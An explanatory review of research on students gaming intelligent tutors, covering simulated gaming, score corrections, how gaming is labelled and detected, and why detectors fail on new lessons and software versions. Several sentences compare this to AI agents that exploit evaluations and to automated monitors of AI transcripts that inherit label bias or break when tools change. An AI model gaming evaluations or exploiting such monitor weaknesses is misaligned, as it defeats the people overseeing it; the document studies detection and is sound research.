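First-attempt scoring can also underestimate what a student knows. If a student knows how to convert miles to feet but asks for a hint to avoid the work, the tutor counts an error. Feng, Heffernan and Koedinger, in *Looking for Sources of Error in Predicting Student's Knowledge*, suspected that something like this was happening in ASSISTments. They used 68 students' first attempts at whole problems to predict their scores on the Massachusetts state mathematics test. The predictions correlated well with the real scores (0.7) but were on average 9 points too low on the 54-point test.

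To find out whether gaming was the cause, they calculated eight measures for each student, such as how often the student went straight to the bottom-out hint or answered in less than a fifth of the normal time. None explained the error to a statistically significant degree, and four correlated with it in the opposite direction from expected. Each student had used the system for only 40 minutes and done about ten problems, so the test was weak. It leaves open whether gaming lowers a first-attempt score much in practice.

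### What simulated gaming does to the models

A tutor's parameters come from the records of earlier students, so if some of those students gamed the system, the parameters may be wrong for everybody. In *Measuring the Impact of Student Gaming Behaviors on Learner Modeling*, Qinyi Liu and colleagues test this by adding artificial gaming to real data, a technique borrowed from research on how attackers corrupt machine-learning training data.

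Liu and colleagues compared three models on two sets of records, 942,752 from 1,709 students who used ASSISTments and 240,237 from 59 students who used a Cognitive Tutor for algebra over a full school year. The first model was Bayesian knowledge tracing. The second, the Additive Factors Model, predicts success by logistic regression and takes account of how often the student has practised the skill. The third, Deep Knowledge Tracing, uses a neural network that takes the student's whole sequence of answers as input.

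For each model, they kept a fifth of the data clean for testing and contaminated the rest at rates of 5, 25 and 50 per cent. They imitated random guessing by changing correct answers to wrong ones and setting the response time to one second. They imitated hint abuse by inserting three to five hint requests up to a second apart, sometimes followed by a fast correct answer. They imitated systematic guessing by generating a quick series of wrong answers followed by a right one.

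They measured the damage by AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a model gives a higher chance of success to a randomly chosen correct answer than to a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Random errors lowered AUC by 15.2 per cent on average. Hint abuse lowered it by 1.83 per cent in the one data set where they could test it, and systematic guessing made almost no difference. The largest single drop was 28 per cent, for the Additive Factors Model with half the data contaminated. These are relative changes, so a 15.2 per cent drop would take an AUC of 0.75 to about 0.64.

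Hint abuse and systematic guessing may affect the skill score more than these results suggest, because AUC measures only how well a model predicts the next answer. A model can do this well while being quite wrong about what the student knows. For example, if a student copies every answer and the tutor counts them as correct, a model that keeps predicting correct answers will be right each time but will misjudge the student's skill. Liu and colleagues left the effect on mastery estimates to future work, although they suggest that a tutor could judge a student who abuses hints to have mastered a skill and assign material that is too hard.

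The test data are also clean, so they show only whether gaming by some students worsens predictions about students whose records have no added gaming. They don't show how badly the model misjudges the students who game, which probably matters more to a teacher.

The figure for random errors may overstate the effect of real guessing, because the simulation turned correct answers into errors. Real guessers are sometimes right, and they tend to guess on steps they would have got wrong anyway. The simulated errors are much harsher and resemble careless clicking by students who know the material. Even the lowest contamination rate, 5 per cent, is above the 3 per cent of time that observers recorded students gaming in 2004, though share of time and share of records aren't the same thing.

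### Correcting the score

A researcher can also try to correct the skill estimate afterwards, without changing the tutor, for example by letting the guess and slip parameters vary with the situation. In ordinary knowledge tracing, a wrong answer has the same chance of being a slip whether it came after half a second or after a minute of work. San Pedro and colleagues describe a method, introduced by Baker, Corbett and Aleven in 2008, that estimates this chance separately for each action.

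The method begins with ordinary knowledge tracing. For every wrong answer, it uses the student's next two answers to estimate the probability that the student knew the skill when they made the error. If both are right, the error was probably a slip. This can't be done live, because it depends on answers the student hasn't given yet. So the researchers fit a regression that predicts the slip probability from logged data, such as the speed of the action and the student's history of asking for help. In the ASSISTments data, its predictions for new students correlated at 0.458 with the probabilities from the first stage.

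San Pedro and colleagues used this as a measure of carelessness, but the same idea applies to guesses. In the earlier example, a tutor wrongly counted three copied answers as correct. If the model detected from their speed that they were not evidence of skill and raised G to 0.90, the factor (1 − S)/G would be 1 and the answers would not change the odds. The estimate would still rise from 0.30 to 0.37, 0.43 and 0.49, because the model assumes a 10 per cent chance of learning each time. A full correction would have to lower T as well. The method also relies on the student giving the following answers honestly. If a student copies three answers in a row and all three count as correct, the second and third make it look as if the student knew the skill on the first.

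Another approach builds speed into the score. Bolsinova (2018), in *Models for hint use*, discusses a rule by Maris and van der Maas under which a right answer gains points equal to the time remaining and a wrong answer loses the same number. With a limit of 20 seconds, an answer after 2 seconds gains or loses 18 points. A blind guess among four options at that speed therefore loses 9 points on average (a quarter of 18 minus three-quarters of 18), and a faster guess loses more.

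The rule works against guessers but would reward copying, since a student who takes the answer from a hint answers quickly and correctly. Bolsinova proposes treating hint use, like response time, as information about the student's ability, and testing such models on data from Duolingo, the language-learning app.

Standardised tests have no hints, so the main problem is rapid guessing, where a student answers too quickly to have read the question. How often a student does this can change from one day to the next. NWEA's *School & test engagement*, a collection of research summaries from an American testing organisation, describes a study by Steven Wise of more than 100,000 tests that students retook within a day. The students' engagement often differed between the two sittings, although their ability in mathematics or reading is unlikely to have changed much in that time.

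An effort-moderated model handles rapid guesses by setting a minimum response time for each question. If the student takes longer than the minimum, the model relates ability to the chance of success in the usual way. If the student answers faster, the model assigns a fixed chance of success, such as one in four, regardless of ability. A rapid guess therefore doesn't affect the ability estimate, whether it is right or wrong.

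Suppose a student takes 30 questions of a 40-question test seriously and gets 24 right, then guesses on the other 10 and gets 2 right. The raw score is 26 out of 40, or 65 per cent. An effort-moderated estimate that treats the questions as equally difficult leaves out the guesses and gives 24 out of 30, or 80 per cent. That is a fair correction if the student guessed because the lesson was nearly over. But if the student guessed on the hardest questions and could have answered only 3 of the 10 honestly, the honest score would have been 27 out of 40, or 68 per cent, which is much closer to the raw score than to the corrected one. Evaluators of AI agents face a similar choice when they decide whether to count an exploited run as a failure or leave it out. In a tutor, leaving out the gamed steps is especially risky if students tend to game on the steps they know least well, because the remaining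 steps will make them look better than they are.

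## How gaming is labelled and detected

To correct a score for gaming, a researcher has to know which steps the student gamed. Researchers can't check this against a true record, because gaming depends on the student's intent. They therefore ask trained people to judge from the student's behaviour whether a step was gamed, and treat these judgements as the ground truth that a detector has to reproduce.

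### Watching students in class

Observers in the 2004 classroom study put each observation into one of six categories, including gaming. Baker and colleagues counted behaviour as gaming only if the student entered wrong answers or used help rapidly and systematically, several times within the 20-second observation. Observing students in a fixed order kept the observers from favouring those who were doing something dramatic.

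In the practice class, the two observers' figures correlated at 0.99 for the whole class and 0.79 for individual students. Both correlations are weaker evidence of agreement than they look. The published statistics imply that the 0.99 comes from six pairs of figures, one per category, and the 0.79 from 144 pairs, which would fit 24 students and six categories. In the main study, students spent 78 per cent of their time simply working on the tutor. If the practice class was similar, two observers who agreed about how much time students spent working would get a high correlation even if they disagreed about who was gaming.

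An observer in the room can notice things the log doesn't record, such as a neighbour reading out an answer. But the rule about rapid actions excludes slow methods like picking familiar problems, and an observer who starts watching a student halfway through a step doesn't know what the student tried a minute earlier. Observation also gives only a rate for each student and doesn't label particular actions in the log.

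### Reading the log afterwards

A text replay shows a stretch of the log as a readable list of the time, the step, the student's entry and the tutor's response. A coder reads the replay and labels it as gaming or not. *Integrating Large Language Models and Machine Learning to Detect Struggle* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which coders labelled replays two to six times faster than they labelled classroom or video observations, with only slightly lower agreement than in the classroom. Coders can also label logs from years ago, without visiting a school.

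*A Constraints-Based Approach to Fully Interpretable Neural Networks for Detecting Learner Behaviors* (Pinto and Paquette, 2025) describes a set of labelled replays that several detectors share. The replays come from 59 students who used a Cognitive Tutor for algebra over a whole school year. An expert labelled 10,397 clips, most of them five actions long, and judged 708 (6.8 per cent) to be gaming.

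With so few gaming clips, simple percentage agreement is misleading. Two coders who each picked 7 per cent of the clips at random would agree on 87 per cent of them, nearly always because both had said "not gaming". Researchers use Cohen's kappa to allow for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect agreement.

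Coders may need practice to reach a good kappa. Liu, Wei and colleagues had two graduate students label signs of struggle, rather than gaming, in replays from a marine-science game. Their first-round kappa was 0.45, partly because one had more experience with the game than the other. After they discussed their disagreements, it rose to 0.76 and then 0.78 on new clips. The improvement means that the coders had come to apply the same standard, which could still have been wrong.

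The researchers also gave the replays to GPT-4o, a language model from 2024. With four annotated examples in its instructions, it reached a kappa of 0.70 against the agreed human labels, about the same as a conventional machine-learned detector (0.72). Its kappa fell to 0.45 when the researchers added background information about each task. It also failed to recognise long pauses as a sign of struggle, possibly because the replays gave elapsed times and the model had to subtract them to find each pause. This weakness would matter more for detecting gaming, where gaps of a second or two are often the main evidence, though a replay could list the gaps directly.

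Text replays leave out everything that happens away from the software. A forty-second pause may mean that the student was thinking, chatting or listening to the teacher. A coder who sees only five actions also can't tell whether the student solved the same kind of step easily a week later.

### From a student's rate to single actions

A tutor that responds to gaming needs to know about it as it happens, but classroom observation yields only a rate per student. Baker and colleagues bridged this gap with a latent response model, which they introduced in 2004 and improved in 2005. The word "latent" refers to the missing labels: the model predicts whether each action was gaming, although nobody has labelled the actions. The 2005 version works as follows:

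1. It describes every logged action by 26 base features. Some concern the action itself, such as which part of the interface the student used and how long the action took. Others concern the student's history, such as the number of errors on the same skill in earlier problems.
2. It forms candidate terms from each feature, its square and its product with every other feature. With 26 features there can be up to 26 + 26 + 325 = 377 candidates, and a search procedure selects the ones to keep.
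3. It combines the selected terms to predict, for each action, whether the student was gaming.
4. It calculates the share of each student's actions that it has classed as gaming and compares this with the rate that observers recorded. The fitting procedure looks for the model whose predicted rates come closest to the observed ones.

Suppose observers saw a student gaming in one of eight observations, and the student's log contains 400 actions. The model should class about 50 of them as gaming, but the observations don't show which 50. The model can identify them only by comparing students. If students with high observed rates of gaming also have many runs of quick actions, such runs become a sign of gaming. In the scatterplot lesson, they were among the features most closely associated with harmful gaming, along with a high percentage of errors on skills that involved pop-up menus.

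A search through hundreds of candidate terms can easily find some that fit a few classes by chance. Baker and colleagues guarded against this with cross-validation, which means repeatedly fitting the model with some data left out and testing it on that data. Baker later stressed that all of a student's data should be left out together. If the same students appear in both the training and test data, a good result shows only that the model works on new actions by those students.

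The 2005 version used a different search procedure and added two features for skills that students on the whole either knew before the lesson or failed to learn during it. It also trained the model to find only the harmful gamers, whereas the 2004 version had treated all gaming as the same during training. This change in training made the model much better at telling harmful gamers from harmless ones.

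Baker and colleagues measured accuracy by A′ ("A prime"), the probability that the model correctly identifies which of two students games the system when only one does. This is the same idea as the AUC used for predicting answers, but it compares pairs of students instead of pairs of answers. A′ was 0.85 for distinguishing harmful gamers from non-gamers and 0.96 for distinguishing harmful gamers from harmless ones. Both figures apply only to the class group and lesson that supplied the training data.

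A model with an A′ of 0.85 can still be wrong about most of the students it flags. Suppose 10 of 100 students are harmful gamers and the model's scores follow bell curves of equal width in the two groups. A threshold low enough to catch 8 of the 10 would also flag about 24 of the other 90. Only a quarter of the flagged students would be harmful gamers, so a flag would be a poor basis for accusing a student.

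It is also unclear how much the model detects gaming rather than weak mathematics. Harmful gamers are by definition students who learned poorly, and some of the model's features count past errors. This might explain why the model had less trouble with harmless gamers, who had not learned poorly, than with non-gamers, many of whom knew very little at the start. Because A′ compares whole students, a model could also score well on it while identifying the wrong actions.

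### Thirteen patterns from an expert coder

Other researchers wrote explicit rules for identifying gaming. Aleven and colleagues did this for two kinds of gaming in 2004. In *Towards Understanding Expert Coding of Student Disengagement in Online Learning* (2014), Paquette, de Carvalho and Baker based a set of rules on how an expert coder decides whether a student is gaming.

The researchers used cognitive task analysis, having an expert work through the algebra clips from the 59 students and explain each judgement aloud. From these explanations, they built yes-or-no features for each action, such as whether the student entered an answer similar to the last one, reused an answer in a different part of the problem or was searching for the bottom-out hint. With further advice from the expert, they combined the features into 13 patterns, each two to four actions long. The detector checks every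 run of actions in the log against all 13 patterns and labels every action in a matching run as gaming.

Huang, Dang and colleagues (2023) spell out one of the patterns in *Using latent variable models to make gaming-the-system detection robust to context variations*. The student enters an incorrect answer, then a similar incorrect answer in the same part of the problem, then another similar answer there, right or wrong. Two answers are similar if one or two single-character edits turn one into the other.

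We can apply the pattern to two invented students calculating when the blimp reaches one mile. The right answer is 12.88, and the tutor in this example requires both decimal places.

| What the pattern requires | Student counting upwards | Student unsure about rounding |
|---|---|---|
| An incorrect answer | 12, rejected | 12.9, rejected |
| A similar answer in the same cell, also incorrect | 13, rejected | 12.8, rejected |
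| Another similar answer in the same cell, right or wrong | 14, rejected | 12.88, accepted |

Both sequences match the pattern. The student who counts upwards is guessing systematically, while the other has solved the equation and is struggling only with the format. The pattern has no condition on time, so a student who paused for a minute before each entry would match it too. Some other patterns are stricter. One requires the student to search for the bottom-out hint and then enter two similar wrong answers.

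Pinto and Paquette report that the patterns reproduced the expert's labels with a kappa of 0.430 on the clips that the researchers had used to develop them and 0.330 on held-back clips. An earlier machine-learned model by Baker and de Carvalho, trained on the same labels, reached 0.218 on the held-back clips. Paquette and Baker later built a hybrid that applied machine learning to features derived from the expert's explanations. It reached 0.376, higher than both earlier scores on the held-back clips.

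So the expert's knowledge improved the results, whether as finished patterns or as features for a program to learn from, but it took far more work to collect. In Paquette and Baker's comparison, the 13 patterns were the easiest detector to interpret and the machine-learned model was the hardest. A teacher who wants to know why the detector flagged a student can read the matching pattern, but would learn little from the machine-learned model's weighted sum of products and squares.

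None of these detectors is accurate by ordinary standards. Even the best detector's kappa is about half the kappa between Liu, Wei and colleagues' coders, although those coders were coding a different behaviour.

### Learning the patterns with a neural network

Pinto and Paquette tried to get readable patterns without asking an expert to write them. They trained a small convolutional neural network, which slides a set of filters along its input, on the same algebra clips. Each filter is a grid with a row for each feature and a column for each of three consecutive actions. In an ordinary network, the grid's cells would hold arbitrary numbers, and further layers would mix the results in ways that are hard to follow.

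The researchers added penalties during training to prevent this. One pushed every number in the grid towards 0 or 1, so that a filter either required a feature or ignored it. Another discouraged filters from requiring many features for one action. Two more discouraged impossible combinations, such as an action that is both a help request and an attempt. They also designed the last layer so that the network flags a clip if at least one filter matches it exactly, and otherwise does not. After training, the network amounts to a list of patterns in the same form as the expert's.

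These restrictions made the network hard to train. It repeatedly got stuck, so the researchers restarted training 50 times, each time keeping the more successful filters and resetting the rest. At the end of each round they saved every filter that was right in more than 30 per cent of its matches. This produced 25,981 filters, most of them duplicates. They removed the duplicates and any filter made redundant by a more general one, which left 210. They then chose the best 132 by testing them on a separate set of clips.

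| | 13 expert patterns | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Kappa on held-back clips | 0.330 | 0.319 |
| Precision (share of flagged clips that the expert called gaming) | 0.307 | 0.324 |
| Recall (share of the expert's gaming clips that were flagged) | 0.528 | 0.422 |
| Number of patterns | 13 | 132 |
| Average number of features required per pattern | 5.1 | 12.0 |

For every 100 clips the expert called gaming, the patterns find about 53 and raise 119 false alarms. The network finds about 42 and raises 88. A teacher who dislikes accusing students wrongly might prefer the network, but with either detector, about two-thirds of the flagged clips are ones the expert thought were innocent. The network's overall accuracy is 90.9 per cent, but only about 6 per cent of the test clips were gaming, so a program that never flagged anything would be right about 94 per cent of the time.

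The comparison isn't exact. For simplicity, Pinto and Paquette used only five-action clips, which left 2,170 of them for the test. Their description also suggests that they split the data by clip. If one student's clips could appear in both the training and test sets, the test was easier than one on new students would be.

The network's kappa fell from 0.541 on the training clips to 0.380 on the clips used for choosing filters and 0.319 on the test clips, so some of what it learned was specific to the training data. Pinto and Paquette, however, take the test result as a sign that the network didn't overfit. The expert patterns also did worse on new clips, but their drop was smaller.

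A person can trace every decision the network makes to a pattern and see exactly what matched. But the network uses ten times as many patterns as the expert needed, and each requires more than twice as many features. The researchers have not yet tested whether people can use these explanations to predict what the network will do. The method also depends on the features from the 2014 interviews, so it saves the expert only the last part of the work.

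None of the network's patterns matched any of the expert's 13. On average, 13 or 14 cells of the grid would have to change to turn one of the network's patterns into one of the expert's, and only three pairs were close. Yet the two sets of patterns agree with the expert's labels about equally well, so a detector's agreement with a coder is little evidence that it has captured the coder's reasons.

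### The same clicks from an honest student

All of these detectors learn from labels assigned by coders or observers. If a coder mistakes a certain kind of honest work for gaming, a detector that reproduces the labels perfectly will make the same mistake. So will an automated monitor of AI transcripts built on labels with a similar fault. High agreement between coders doesn't rule out this problem because, as Huang and colleagues point out, two coders with the same limited information can share the same bias. Coders usually see only one student's actions in a short clip. They don't compare them with what other students do on that step, and they don't know how much the student already understands.

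In Huang and colleagues' own algebra tutor, the 13 patterns flagged 18 per cent of students' actions as gaming, compared with 3.5 per cent in an earlier study of another mathematics tutor. The researchers looked for students whom the detector might be misjudging and found 31 with both high rates of detected gaming and high learning gains. Seven of these had low rates once the researchers allowed for task type and the student's knowledge. From the seven, they picked the student with the largest gain in the original version of the tutor and examined one of her problems.

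In the problem, a girl was saving for a present. Her parents had given her three-fifths of its cost, x, and she had earned $50 from babysitting, so she had (3/5)x + 50 in total. The student had to choose a description of each part of this expression from a menu.

She began with 3/5 and 50, which were among the easier parts, and got both right after 15 and 18 seconds. She then tried (3/5)x, which only 34 per cent of students answered correctly, and chose two wrong descriptions after 17 and 8 seconds. She also chose two wrong descriptions for x, after 11 and 12 seconds. Finally, she correctly described the whole expression using the description that the tutor had just rejected for x.

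The detector labelled the last five of these seven actions as gaming because they matched three overlapping patterns, which involve similar wrong answers, switching to another step before getting the first one right, and reusing an answer elsewhere. Part of the problem was the similarity measure, which Huang and colleagues had adapted for text. It treats two descriptions as similar if they share at least half of the important words in the shorter one. "The cost of the present" therefore counts as similar to "The total amount of money you have for the present", since both contain "present". When every option in a menu is about the same purchase, almost any two wrong choices will count as similar.

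Huang and colleagues suggest that the student was working productively. Her pauses were long enough for thought, her wrong answers were relevant, and leaving a hard step for later is a sensible strategy. But they chose her because she had learned a lot, and nobody asked her what she was doing. The log is also consistent with her working through the menu by elimination at a moderate pace.

They recommend that a detector give more weight to the time spent on each action, the difficulty of the step and what the student does in the rest of the problem. This would have helped here, because a coder who saw only the last five actions would find four wrong answers in a row and then a reused one that happened to be right, and would miss the two steps that she had just solved on the first try.

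## Whether detectors work on new students, lessons and years

A detector is most useful with students whom nobody has observed, often in lessons newer than the detector. Baker and colleagues had reason to doubt that their early detectors would stay accurate in these conditions. They had seen students teach each other new ways to game, so next year's class might behave differently, and lessons on different topics had different menus, cells and tools.

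### New classes and new lessons

In 2005 they tested their latent response model on new students and new lessons. They applied a version trained on their 2003 students to the 2004 students without altering it, and then did the reverse. Using only the 2004 students, they also trained detectors on either the scatterplot lesson or a geometry lesson on the surface area of solids and applied them to the other. The table gives A′ for distinguishing harmful gamers from students whom observers never saw gaming, where 0.5 is chance.

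| Trained on | Moved to | A′ before the move | A′ after the move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 students | 2004 students | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| 2004 students | 2003 students | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| Scatterplot lesson | Geometry lesson | 0.92 | 0.55 |
| Geometry lesson | Scatterplot lesson | 0.80 | 0.53 |

The detectors lost some accuracy on a new class but stayed well above chance. They lost more at telling harmful gamers from harmless ones, where A′ fell from 0.96 to 0.69 in one direction and from 0.94 to 0.75 in the other. They did not work on a new lesson. Neither of the last two results differs significantly from chance.

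Yet the observers noticed no substantial difference in gaming between the two lessons, and students who gamed more in one tended to game more in the other, though the correlation was weak (0.22). The signs of harmful gaming in the logs did differ. In the scatterplot lesson, the best signs included frequent errors on pop-up menus and quick actions on steps that needed a number. In the geometry lesson, two of the top three signs were runs of help requests.

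Baker and colleagues suggested that the students' overall strategy was the same but that the interface and the teaching changed its details. For example, a student who wants to finish without working can guess through a menu in a few clicks, which leaves a run of errors in the log. If the step asks for a surface area, guessing almost never works and hints are quicker, so the log records many help requests instead. An observer would call both gaming, but a detector that relies on menu errors would miss the second.

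An unlucky choice of features does not fully explain the problem. The six best candidates from the scatterplot lesson had an average correlation of 0.06 with gaming in the geometry lesson, and the six best from geometry averaged 0.09 in the scatterplot lesson.

Training one model on both lessons gave a good fit to each (0.82 and 0.77). But when the researchers tried this model on the 2003 students in the scatterplot lesson, A′ was 0.54, compared with 0.77 for a model trained only on the 2004 scatterplot data. They found this surprising and didn't explain it. With hundreds of candidate terms, the search may have found a combination that fit both lessons only for the 2004 students.

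By 2008 the same group had a detector that transferred to new lessons without retraining. Training on several lessons improved transfer by more than the extra data alone would explain, probably because a feature tied to one lesson's menus stops being useful once the training data include lessons without those menus.

### Another tutoring system

Moving a detector to a different tutor is a harder test. *Cross-System Transfer of Machine Learned and Knowledge Engineered Models* (Paquette, Baker and colleagues, 2015) compared a model made of the 13 expert patterns with three machine-learned detectors. All four used the signs of gaming the expert had described, such as a very short pause or the reuse of an answer in another part of the problem. One machine-learned detector relied mainly on new patterns that a program had assembled from these signs. Another counted how often each sign or type of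 action occurred in a clip, and the third combined both approaches.

The researchers built all four detectors on clips from the algebra tutor. They then applied the detectors without changes to the scatterplot lesson, which runs on the same platform, and to ASSISTments. The table shows kappa, which measures agreement with human coders beyond chance.

| Detector | Algebra tutor | Scatterplot lesson | ASSISTments |
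|---|---|---|---|
| 13 expert patterns | 0.330 | 0.483 | 0.256 |
| Machine-learned patterns | 0.477 | 0.451 | 0.248 |
| Machine-learned counts | 0.332 | 0.331 | 0.173 |
| Patterns and counts combined | 0.457 | 0.438 | 0.235 |

Machine learning improved the detectors on the algebra tutor, but on both new systems the expert patterns did as well as the detectors that used machine learning, or better. Paquette and colleagues suggest that the learning procedure had adapted too closely to the algebra tutor.

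The scatterplot results look much better than those from 2005, perhaps because "a similar wrong answer" means the same thing in any lesson, whereas "an error on a pop-up menu" does not. But the 2005 detectors had to find students who gamed and learned poorly, while the detectors tested on the scatterplot lesson had to match a coder's labels for short clips. The scatterplot figures also come from clips on which two coders agreed, which leaves out the hardest cases. Only 19 of those clips showed gaming, so the differences between detectors in that column could easily be due to chance.

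ASSISTments was harder for the detectors because its problems are structured differently. A clip has only one action if the student answers the whole problem correctly at once, but it may have dozens if the student struggles. In the full data, 73 per cent of clips had fewer than three actions. On a sample with the natural mix of clip lengths, the machine-learned patterns had a kappa of only 0.075, compared with 0.228 for the expert's patterns.

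The counting detector looks better when measured by A′. It scored 0.890 on the same sample, slightly higher than on the algebra tutor. Much of that score probably comes from easy comparisons, since a student who solves a problem in one or two actions has hardly had time to game. On a sample limited to clips of 4 to 25 actions, its A′ was 0.763.

Even so, the imported detectors weren't much worse than the two researchers had built for ASSISTments, which had kappas of 0.181 in 2006 and 0.370 in 2013. For a school or company that can't afford to label thousands of clips, the expert patterns would have been a reasonable starting point.

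### The same product sixteen years later

A detector can also fail in the tutor it was built for, because the software changes over time. Levin, Baker and colleagues (2022) call this "detector rot" in *Evaluating Gaming Detector Model Robustness Over Time*. They compared logs from the Cognitive Tutor in 2005 with logs from 2021, by which time its publisher, Carnegie Learning, had renamed it MATHia.

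The company had replaced a multi-window Java program with a web application and changed how hints worked. In 2005 a student could click through the hints without delay, and any hint request on the first attempt counted as an error. By 2021 the tutor imposed a delay of a few seconds before the second hint and short delays before later ones, and only the bottom-out hint counted as an error. Hint requests a second apart, one of the clearest signs of gaming in the old logs, were therefore almost impossible in the new ones.

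The old data came with 18,737 labels. For the new data, two coders practised on 60 clips until they agreed reasonably well (a kappa of 0.62), and one of them then labelled 594 usable clips, of which 31 showed gaming. Levin and colleagues calculated the same 153 features for both periods and trained four kinds of model. The decision tree, which sorts clips by a series of yes-or-no questions, was the closest to the original detector. The random forest and XGBoost each combine many such trees, and the fourth model was a neural network. The figures are AUCs, so 0.5 again means performance no better than chance.

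| Model | Trained and tested on 2005 | Trained on 2005, tested on 2021 | Trained and tested on 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 0.736 | 0.716 | 0.738 |
| Random forest | 0.784 | 0.509 | 0.929 |
| Neural network | 0.649 | 0.398 | 0.879 |
| XGBoost | 0.763 | 0.333 | 0.921 |

The old decision tree still worked, but the other three models performed at or below chance. XGBoost's AUC of 0.333 means that, when comparing a gaming clip with an honest one, it rated the honest clip as more likely to be gaming two times out of three. Nobody could have predicted this from the 2005 results. The researchers had tested each model on students left out of training, which is the standard precaution, and XGBoost had done better than the decision tree.

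The way the tutor classifies mistakes may be part of the explanation. It logs a wrong answer as a "bug" if it matches a known misconception, and otherwise as an ordinary error. Ordinary errors are stronger evidence of gaming, because a student who is guessing rarely happens to give an answer that matches a common misconception. But the developers kept adding misconceptions to the list, so the same wrong answer could be an error in the 2005 log and a bug in the 2021 log. The old XGBoost model relied heavily on these categories. The decision tree used them too, but also used a wider range of other features, including whether the student was trying a step for the first time. Levin and colleagues couldn't establish which change caused the decline, because the interface, the content and the students had all changed together.

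The decision tree may have lost a good deal of accuracy or none. The test included only 31 gaming clips, so the 95 per cent confidence interval around the tree's score of 0.716 runs from roughly 0.61 to 0.82. The tree was a mediocre detector to begin with. A random forest trained on the new labels scored far higher (0.929), so anyone who can relabel regularly has little reason to prefer the tree.

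### Gaming compared with what is normal

The expert patterns had transferred best in 2015, but they later failed in the algebra tutor that Huang and colleagues studied. Drop-down menus triggered the patterns, and in the tutor's original version stronger students did more of the menu tasks. In a redesigned version that spread the menus across the units, students with more detected gaming did learn less.

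Test designers face a similar problem when students answer questions of unequal difficulty. A student who scores 60 per cent on hard questions may know more than one who scores 80 per cent on easy questions. Item response theory accounts for this by estimating each question's difficulty and each student's ability together. In the simplest model, the log odds of a correct answer equal the student's ability minus the question's difficulty.

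In 2022 Huang and colleagues applied the same idea to gaming. Their model predicts whether the expert patterns will flag an action:

log[p / (1 − p)] = F + a × (pre-test score) + b × (practice so far) + θ

p is the probability of a flag, and F is a constant that depends on the format of the task, such as a menu or a table, as do the weights a and b. θ is the student's own gaming tendency, which averages zero across students. It is a latent variable, meaning that nobody observes it directly. A student has a high θ only if the patterns flag them more often than they would flag a typical student with the same pre-test score and practice on the same tasks.

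In the published estimates for the first dataset, a student with an average pre-test score and an average amount of practice has a 27 per cent probability of a flag on a menu task (log odds of −0.97) and a 3 per cent probability on a table task (log odds of −3.59). Suppose two such students, Ana and Ben, each perform 200 actions.

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged actions on menu tasks | 44 of 160 | 16 of 40 |
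| Flagged actions on table tasks | 1 of 40 | 8 of 160 |
| All flagged actions | 45 of 200 (22.5%) | 24 of 200 (12%) |
| Flags expected for a typical student on the same tasks | 45 | 15 |
| Estimated tendency θ | 0 | 0.6 |

Ana's 45 flags are exactly what the model predicts, given that she did mostly menu tasks. Ben has only 24 flags, but that is nine more than predicted. A θ of 0.6 raises his chance of a flag to 41 per cent on menus and 5 per cent on tables, which accounts for his 24 flags. His odds of a flag are e^0.6, or 1.8, times those of a typical student doing the same work. The full model would move his estimate somewhat towards zero, since some of his extra flags over 200 actions could be due to chance.

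Huang and colleagues developed the model on data from autumn 2019 and then fitted it to two later groups of students. The table shows how students' gaming correlated with their learning gains, with gaming measured first as the raw share of flagged actions and then as the adjusted tendency.

| Students | Both versions of the tutor | Original version | Redesigned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2019 (129) | −0.02 → −0.18 | 0.14 → −0.02 | −0.29 → −0.41 |
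| Spring 2020 (222) | −0.04 → −0.20 | 0.16 → −0.19 | −0.13 → −0.21 |
| Autumn 2021 (99) | −0.29 → −0.36 | 0.00 → −0.20 | −0.52 → −0.48 |

The adjustment strengthened the negative correlation in eight of the nine comparisons. The later datasets are the fairer test because the researchers had chosen the model's terms partly for how well they worked on the first. The correlations are still modest. A correlation of −0.20 accounts for only 4 per cent of the variation in learning gains.

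To check whether the measure is consistent, they also randomly split each student's task formats into two halves and estimated gaming separately in each. The raw shares from the two halves correlated at −0.20, 0.06 and 0.11 in the three datasets, and the adjusted tendencies correlated at 0.24, 0.25 and 0.32. So the adjusted measure captures something about the student that persists across task formats, but only weakly.

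Whether a redesign appears to reduce gaming can depend on how gaming is measured. In spring 2020, gaming as measured by the raw detector was 9 percentage points lower in the redesigned tutor than in the original. But menus and a related format made up 31 per cent of students' actions in the original and only 6 per cent in the redesign. After adjustment, there was no detectable difference in gaming, and students had learned about the same amount with either version. Huang and colleagues conclude that the raw measure was biased. That is reasonable if most of the flagged clicking on menus was harmless trial and error. If it was real gaming, removing the menus did reduce it, and the adjustment hides the improvement.

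This is a general weakness of measuring gaming against the norm. The average tendency is zero by construction, so if a badly designed menu led the whole class to guess, the model would count guessing on that menu as normal. It also counts extra gaming by students with low pre-test scores as normal on the formats where such students usually game more, even though the 2004 study found that most of its frequent gamers had low pre-test scores. The adjusted tendency is therefore better for comparing students than for judging an environment.

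Huang and colleagues have not tested the model live on new students. A tutor would have to start each new student's estimate at the average and update it as data arrived. They propose that the tutor could meanwhile respond only when the expert patterns flag a student on an action where they would be unlikely to flag a typical student.

### What it costs to check a detector again

In these studies, detector performance suffered less from new students than from changes in what the log records or in how honest students' work appears in it. Menus, hint delays, new error categories and problems of a different length all made old signs of gaming rarer, more common or less meaningful. A monitor for AI agents would probably have the same weakness, because new tools can change what an honest transcript looks like even when the model stays the same.

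The usual check is to label new clips, but gaming is rare, so most of the labelled clips show honest work. At the 5 per cent rate in the 2021 logs, a coder has to read about 2,000 clips to find 100 that show gaming. With a sample of that size, the margin of error on an AUC near 0.7 would be about 0.06 either way, compared with 0.10 for the 594 clips that Levin and colleagues used. Leaving out very short clips reduces the number a coder has to read to find each case of gaming. When Paquette and colleagues left them out in ASSISTments, the share of gaming clips rose from 3.5 to 8.5 per cent. But a detector's results on such a sample don't show how it will perform on ordinary work.

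New human labels might not have exposed the problem that Huang and colleagues found. They did not compare the expert patterns with human labels in their own tutor, and coders looking at short clips might have made the same mistakes. They found the failure because the students had taken tests before and after using the tutor. Such tests take up lesson time, and a few dozen students are not enough. Nearly 200 are needed for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a correlation of −0.20 at the usual 5 per cent significance level.

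## Why students game: the student or the software

Students may game a tutor because they care more about finishing than learning, dislike mathematics or feel frustrated. They may also do it because the software is so confusing that guessing seems sensible. The cause affects how much rewriting the lesson or lecturing the students would help.

### What students said about themselves

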